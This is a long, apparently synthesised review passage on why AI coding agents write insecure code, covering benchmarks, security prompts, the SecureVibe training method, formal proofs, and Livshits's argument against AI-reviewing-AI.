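Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in Firefox, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped find serious flaws in PHP. Yet most of their working solutions on Endor Labs' leaderboard were insecure, and so were more than half of those from Fable 5.1, which ranked first.

The comparison mixes different languages and kinds of flaw, so it can't show that a model would recognise the particular flaws it writes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this more directly by asking each model to review its own programs for security vulnerabilities. It used 89 programs that Z3, an automated theorem prover, had shown to be vulnerable. The models correctly identified 70 of them (78.7%), close to the 69.9% that Sun and colleagues found with coding agents.

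The paper concludes that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it when writing code. That is a reasonable reading of the 70 programs, but the models missed the flaw in the other 19 even when looking for one. As with Sun and colleagues' figure, the rate of false alarms is unknown.

One difference between writing code and hunting for bugs is that a request to find a vulnerability names the goal. Naming the goal helped in VIBEPASS, and a one-sentence security reminder helped GPT-5.6 Sol in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Even with such a reminder, though, a coding agent has to write code that both works and is secure, whereas a bug hunter only has to find flaws.

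Bug hunters also get clear feedback on whether a flaw is real. For memory flaws, the tool AddressSanitizer stops a program and prints a report when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox with this kind of check, and all 112 were real. An agent writing a new feature usually has no equivalent check for security. *SecReason* (2026) reports that between 13.2% and 35.6% of the working programs from six reasoning models failed security tests, and describes a case where a model reviewed its own code without outside feedback and missed a flaw.

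SWE-Test measured how much feedback helps an agent reach a branch. Missing feedback plausibly also explains much of the insecure code, though this is an inference. Shi and colleagues noticed that agents without feedback sometimes stopped after a near miss because they had no sign that they had missed. A coding agent whose functional tests all pass is in a similar position, since those tests may not reveal that its code is insecure.

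The need for a clear test of whether a flaw is real also limits what the famous discoveries prove. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because they are easy to confirm. A missing login check doesn't crash anything, so the same method would not detect it automatically. Deng and colleagues' audit showed that models can find such flaws, but human reviewers had to help confirm them.

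Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks bug hunting may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. His reasons are that there is a large public record of past flaws, running a program gives quick feedback, and the work is mostly search. This is an expert's opinion, but it fits the results above.

Finding a flaw also depends on searching thoroughly. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Eddie Zhang tried several AI tools on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Leading models found it only some of the time, and one autonomous tool missed it after almost 12 hours. A locally run model found it every time because its harness made it read the project file by file. Nearly every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. The test covered only one flaw, and reading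 one file at a time would probably work less well for a mistake like the one in Home Assistant, which involved two distant parts of the program.

Repeated attempts help someone looking for a flaw much more than someone trying to avoid all of them. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand independent runs have about a 63% chance of finding it, and the failed runs cost only money. But if a coding agent makes the secure choice 99% of the time, and a program requires 100 independent choices, the whole program has only about a 37% chance of being secure. The same model could therefore be very good at finding flaws but still fail to write secure programs reliably.

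Nobody has measured these probabilities for real projects, but two of the benchmarks show the effect on a small scale. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, the best result rises from 60 to 64 if a challenge counts as solved when any of the three models caused a crash. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the best model's score roughly halves if it has to succeed on all three versions of a task.

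## Attempts to close the gap: prompts, training and proofs

To address insecure code written by agents, some researchers have changed the instructions, some have retrained the model, and others have had models prove that finished code has a certain property. Each remedy also tests an explanation of why the code is insecure. For example, if agents wrote insecure code only because nobody had asked for security, asking for it would solve the problem.

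### More specific instructions on SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues compared three prompts on SusVibes, all with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. The first was the general reminder from their main experiment. The second added the step in which the agent picks likely weakness types from a list before writing any code. The third added the correct weakness type to the reminder.

| Prompt | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share of working solutions |
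|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Reminder, and the agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Reminder, and the prompt names the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The number of tasks with secure solutions rose from 22 to 27 and 28 out of 186. The agent attempted each task only once, so the gain of five or six could be partly luck. Even when the agent knew exactly which weakness to avoid, nearly three quarters of its working solutions were insecure. Even if the gain is real, then, not knowing the type of attack explains only a small part of the problem.

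Both longer prompts also reduced the amount of working code. The table shows where the losses came from, using results from the first version of the benchmark. It compares outcomes for the same tasks with the general reminder (rows) and with the weakness named (columns), as percentages of all tasks.

| With the reminder | Not working when named | Working but insecure when named | Secure when named |
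|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | 35.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Working but insecure | 5.6% | 40.0% | 4.0% |
| Working and secure | 3.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Naming the weakness moved 4.0% of tasks from insecure to secure, but another 3.4% went from secure to not working. The two effects almost cancelled out, and SecPass was 10.5% with either prompt. Zhao and colleagues think the agent focused so much on security that it neglected unusual functional cases. In a task from Wagtail, for example, the agent succeeded in 81 steps with the general reminder. With the extra instructions, it spent 4 steps on security tests and 72 on the feature, which didn't work.

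Some of these changes would probably have happened if the agent had run twice with the same prompt. About as many insecure solutions stopped working (5.6%) as broken ones started to work (5.1%), which is what random variation would produce. The loss of secure solutions looks less random, because no task moved in the opposite direction, but it involves only six or seven tasks.

Zhao and colleagues found that a security prompt reduced the amount of working code less when it named the exact weakness than when it left the agent to choose one. They had expected more specific prompts to cause a larger reduction. The extra step of choosing may explain the difference.

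### A list of requirements for new applications

In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, published in August 2026, Andročec reports a much larger effect. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 built six small web applications twice, once from a prompt that described only the features and once from a prompt that also listed security requirements. The list was the same for all six applications and included storing passwords as salted hashes, keeping secrets out of the code and checking who may access each resource. Andročec then examined the 12 programs with scanners, automated probes of the running application and manual tests.

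The requirements cut the number of confirmed findings from 51 to 24, and the number fell in every application. All 13 findings of critical or high severity were in the versions without the requirements. One of those versions had the key for signing login tokens written into its code, so an attacker could have forged a token and taken over any account. Only manual testing showed that this attack worked.

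Several differences in design could explain why this result looks so much better than the one from SusVibes. For example, even the simplest SusVibes prompt asked for good security practice, whereas Andročec's baseline didn't mention security. The first request for security may bring much of the benefit. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, a single sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

The measures also differ. A SusVibes solution passes or fails on whether it avoids one particular flaw. Andročec counted findings, most of them minor configuration problems, so an application could lose half of its findings and still be open to attack. All six improved versions still had at least two findings, so a rule that failed any program with a finding would have recorded no improvement, though that rule would have been far too strict for findings this minor.

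The type of task probably matters most. When an agent builds an application from scratch, it can use a general list to decide how to store passwords and set cookies. In an existing project, many of those decisions have already been made, and the danger may lie in how the new code interacts with them. The agent in the Django task could not have learned from Andročec's list that an early return reveals which accounts exist.

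The small sample makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction. If the requirements made no difference, all six comparisons would favour them only about once in 64 experiments. But Andročec was the only person who judged the findings, and he designed the applications around the same OWASP risk categories that the list of requirements was based on. For instance, one application fetches web addresses that users supply, and one requirement is to restrict such addresses. The list therefore fitted these applications better than it might fit others.

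### The same idea on 400 applications

In November, Andročec repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by about 35%, and the effect was similar for both agents. Nobody checked by hand whether the findings were exploitable.

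High-severity findings in the code that the agents wrote fell from 103 to 54, but total high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398 because the agents met the requirements partly by installing more packages. The average number of packages that an application listed rose from about three to more than six, and some of these packages depended on others with known flaws. The smaller study had found no high-severity issues in the versions with requirements, a result that Andročec now revises.

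Some of the extra packages served no purpose. Twenty of the JavaScript specifications described applications without users or accounts. The agents installed a login or session package in 36 of 38 such applications when the prompt contained the security paragraph, and in 17 of 38 when it did not. The paragraph asked for secure session cookies and hashed passwords, and the agents apparently treated these as features to build.

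A warning about a package doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit the application, and these warnings mostly concerned tools used to build the packages. Three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from added packages. Twelve applications met the same requirements with alternatives and had no high-severity warnings. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might therefore prevent most of the warnings, but Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test the idea.

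The paragraph reduced findings by about 40% in simpler applications and by 26% to 30% in more complex ones. The difference is uncertain, but it fits Andročec's explanation that a list mainly improves settings that every application needs, which make up a smaller share of the problems in a large program.

### When secure code fails the functional tests

Neither of Andročec's studies ran a full set of functional tests, so they could have missed the loss of working code that Zhao and colleagues found. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* measured both security and function. Its author built a tool that selects relevant requirements from a security manual and gives them to the model before it writes code.

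On 59 short Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, the number of solutions that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, while the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both sets of tests rose from 12 to 18, a gain that could be due to chance. On 28 BaxBench scenarios with one direct request to the model, the combined score barely changed, from 17 to 18.

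In that BaxBench run, the requirements led to six functional failures on tasks the model had otherwise got right. Two were ordinary coding mistakes, and in the other four the code was stricter than the test expected. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with a five-character password that the task description never mentioned.

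Part of the apparent trade-off between security and function may therefore come from tests that penalise reasonable precautions. Zhao and colleagues do not count such failures separately, so their share of the loss on SusVibes is unknown. The evidence from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* is also weakened because the author was evaluating his own tool and alone decided why each solution failed.

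### Training on four kinds of task

Training could make an agent consider attackers without a special prompt. Wang and colleagues concluded from agents' logs that insecure agents rarely plan or test for the relevant threat, so they designed a training method, SecureVibe, to teach agents to do both. They applied it to Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small open model.

In the first stage, the model learned by imitating a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. Wang and colleagues had MiniMax M2.7 attempt each training task 20 times and kept only the successful attempts as examples.

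| Training task | What the model received | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | A feature request | The code passed the functional and security tests. |
| Security coding | The request and the weakness to avoid | The code passed both sets of tests. |
| Security planning | The request and a list of possible weaknesses | The model picked out the real weakness. |
| Security testing | The request and the real weakness | The model's test told a vulnerable version from a secure one. |

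Planning and testing made up only 205 of the 1,648 examples. To see whether they mattered, Wang and colleagues trained other copies of the model on coding examples alone. They measured the results on PatchEval-Gen, where the task is to add features to existing projects, and AutoBaxBench, where the task is to build new backends.

| Training | FuncPass, existing projects | SecPass, existing projects | SecPass, new backends |
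|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 27.9% |
| Mixture of coding examples | 54.7% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| All four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 32.2% |
| All four tasks, then rewards | 60.7% | 14.0% | 33.9% |
| All four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 32.9% |

Training the agent only to copy secure solutions made it slightly better at producing working code for existing projects, but lowered its SecPass from 13.3% to 9.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to imitate how a feature is built without learning to recognise the risk. This is plausible because a finished solution rarely shows what a particular check is for. However, the drop was about four tasks in 100, and the same training raised SecPass on new backends by more than nine points.

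The mixture of coding examples is a fairer comparison for judging planning and testing, since it was about the same size as the four-task set. Four-task training scored 2.7 points higher than the mixture on existing projects and 8.1 points higher on new backends. This supports the view that agents benefit from practice at finding threats as well as writing code, but it doesn't show whether planning or testing was responsible for the gains. On existing projects, four-task training also left SecPass slightly below the untrained model's.

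### Rewards and hints

In the second stage, the model learned from its own attempts. One version used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code changes submitted | −1 |
| Changes that cannot be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Code that fails the functional tests | −0.5 |
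| Working but insecure code | 0.5 |
| Working and secure code | 1 |

Training compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* receives reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in training is (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the attempts. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

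This scheme can reinforce insecure code when secure solutions are rare. Suppose that two of four attempts fail the functional tests and the other two work but are insecure. The average reward is 0, so the insecure solutions have positive weights and the model learns to write more code like them. If one attempt is secure, it gets the largest weight in the group. About 30% of attempts on new backends earned the full reward, compared with 15% on existing projects, so the model had fewer secure solutions to learn from on existing projects.

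The hint-guided version adds a second source of feedback. The same model acts as both student and teacher, but only the teacher receives the most detailed security hint, which includes specific attack inputs.

1. The student attempts the task from the ordinary request.
2. At each point in the student's text, the teacher calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token, given the hint.
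3. Training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move towards the teacher's.

If *x* is the request, *h* the hint and *y* the text so far, training brings *p*(next token | *x*, *y*) closer to *p*(next token | *x*, *h*, *y*). The student gets guidance throughout each attempt, even a failed one. After training, the model works without hints.

Hints produced the best SecPass on existing projects (15.3%), and rewards produced the best on new backends (33.9%). Neither figure comes from a clean test, though. Wang and colleagues used 420 of AutoBaxBench's 560 tasks for the second stage and 420 for the evaluation, so at least 280 tasks must have been used for both.

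### Results on unfamiliar weaknesses

A better test of the training uses tasks and weaknesses that were not in the training data. SusVibes has 78 tasks that involve at least one weakness type missing from that data.

| Training | FuncPass | SecPass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 7.7% |
| All four tasks | 30.8% | 12.8% |
| All four tasks, then rewards | 33.3% | 15.4% |
| All four tasks, then hints | 38.5% | 19.2% |

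The hint-guided model solved 15 of the 78 tasks securely, compared with 6 for the original. A gain this large is unlikely to be chance, but much of it came from writing more working code. Working solutions rose from 16 to 30, and at the original model's rate, about 11 of those 30 would have been secure. So roughly five of the nine extra secure solutions came from better programming and four from better security.

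"Unfamiliar" here means only that the CWE number was missing from the training data, so the model could still have been trained on a closely related weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened on BaxBench, where training on path traversal seems to have helped with unsafe file uploads.

The hint-guided model still failed to produce working, secure code for about four in five of the 78 tasks, and half of its working solutions were insecure. Fable 5.1 does much better on Endor Labs' version of the benchmark, but more than half of its working solutions are insecure too. Nobody has published results from this kind of training on a leading model. Leading models may have less to gain because they already plan and test more.

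Security training did not reduce general programming ability. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%, depending on the version. Adding hints to the four-task training slightly lowered the share of working code. Wang and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, explain that focusing too much on security makes the model worse at implementing the feature.

### Proofs that cover every input

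Better prompts and training make flaws less likely, but they cannot guarantee that a particular program has none. A proof can establish, under its stated assumptions, that one chosen property holds for every input, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

A short argument can cover a huge number of inputs because it follows the structure of the code. Suppose a loop copies bytes into a buffer that holds *n* bytes. The position starts at 0, and the loop checks that it is below *n* before each write and increases it by one afterwards. Every write therefore lands inside the buffer, whatever the bytes are and however many arrive.

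In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof assistant verifies every step. This suits language models because a wrong step does no harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*. The checker is also small, so people can examine it much more thoroughly than they could examine everything a model writes.

Researchers used proofs on large programs long before language models could help. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a 2005 C compiler, as one of the first major successes. The obstacle was the amount of expert work required. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

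Language models have reduced the work needed to write formal proofs about software. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, describes Claude Code completing many complex steps alone but still needing an expert to manage the project. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs in the library before it could complete the proof.

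The proof for a library that works with RISC-V chips shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That covers far more inputs than a fuzzer could try, but it leaves out larger inputs, multithreaded programs, applications that use the library differently from the test programs, and flaws other than memory errors.

### Choosing what to prove

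A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the right property. The vulnerable version of html-sanitizer could have come with a valid proof that its cleaning step removes every forbidden tag from every input, and it would still have had the flaw, because normalisation ran after cleaning. An attempt to prove the same property of the library's final output would have failed and exposed the mistake, but someone would have had to choose that property.

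Choosing what to prove is easy for memory errors, because no program should write outside its own buffers. The same property applies to thousands of libraries, and nobody has to understand what each one is for. Proving that a program enforces its access rules requires someone to define those rules first. For Home Assistant's error log, they must decide that the log is private and who may read it. In the Django task, a proof that the function returns the right answer for every password would not show how long the function takes.

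Generic proofs may therefore help least with the kinds of flaw that coding agents handle worst. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, models did far better on memory safety than on information exposure, and most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found came from rules that nobody had stated. Choosing which properties to prove is in effect threat modelling. A language model could propose unstated rules for a person to approve, but the proof would not cover any that the model overlooked.

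### Livshits's case against checking AI with AI

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (February 2026), Livshits argues that neither AI reviewers nor proofs are likely to secure vibe-coded software. The paper includes no new experiments.

It first criticises what Livshits calls "fighting fire with fire", where one model writes code and others review or attack it. The most serious flaws tend to lie behind long chains of unusual conditions, and a large program has far too many possible paths to search, so a defender with a limited budget must miss some. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because an attacker with a better model, more computing power or a useful insight may search elsewhere, and future models may find flaws that today's miss.

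Livshits accepts that proofs could give stronger guarantees, but thinks they fit badly with vibe coding. Unless the whole process is automatic, the developer has to confirm what the program should do, resolve ambiguities and decide what to do when a proof fails. People who habitually accept whatever the agent writes are unlikely to do this carefully. Livshits gives the example of Astrogator, which compares generated code with a formal statement of the user's intent. It verified 83% of correct programs and caught 92% of incorrect ones, but the user still has to confirm the formal statement and deal with the remaining cases.

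The paper's alternative is to enforce security rules while the model writes, so that it cannot produce code that breaks them. A rule might require the code to do a size check before every access to a buffer, or to clean any text before putting it in a web page. Such rules are hard to apply to ordinary language models, which write from beginning to end, because a half-finished program that hasn't cleaned its input might still do so later. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which draft a whole program at once and then refine it. He also argues that most security fixes are local and only one or two lines long, so a rule could usually act within a single function.

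AI review is still useful, although the first part of this argument is right about guarantees. Models found flaws in FFmpeg, Firefox and PHP that had survived years of testing, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once developers repair it. Defenders can also search code before release, when outsiders cannot yet attack it. Attackers have the advantage mainly when defenders search less or are slow to install fixes.

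Kleppmann had given the best reply to the second part two months earlier, when he argued that AI will make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the same case, although the company has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic's 123 libraries are evidence that this has begun. Proving a property such as memory safety needs little input from the developer and could become almost fully automatic, in which case Livshits's objection would matter much less. It still applies to rules specific to one application, because a vibe coder who never reads the code may not read a list of properties either.

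Rules enforced while code is being written have the same limitation, since somebody must choose them. A rule that text must pass through a cleaning function would not have caught the html-sanitizer flaw, because the code did clean the text, but too early. Whether fixes are short also depends on which flaws are counted. Security fixes in SusVibes average about 30 lines and often change more than one file.

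Some evidence already supports building security rules into the tools around the model, which doesn't require a new way of generating code. Ong and Vikati's agents did much better in FastAPI than in Next.js, partly because of FastAPI's ready-made components. A framework that required a login for every page and file by default would have protected Home Assistant's log even if the agent had never considered who might request it.
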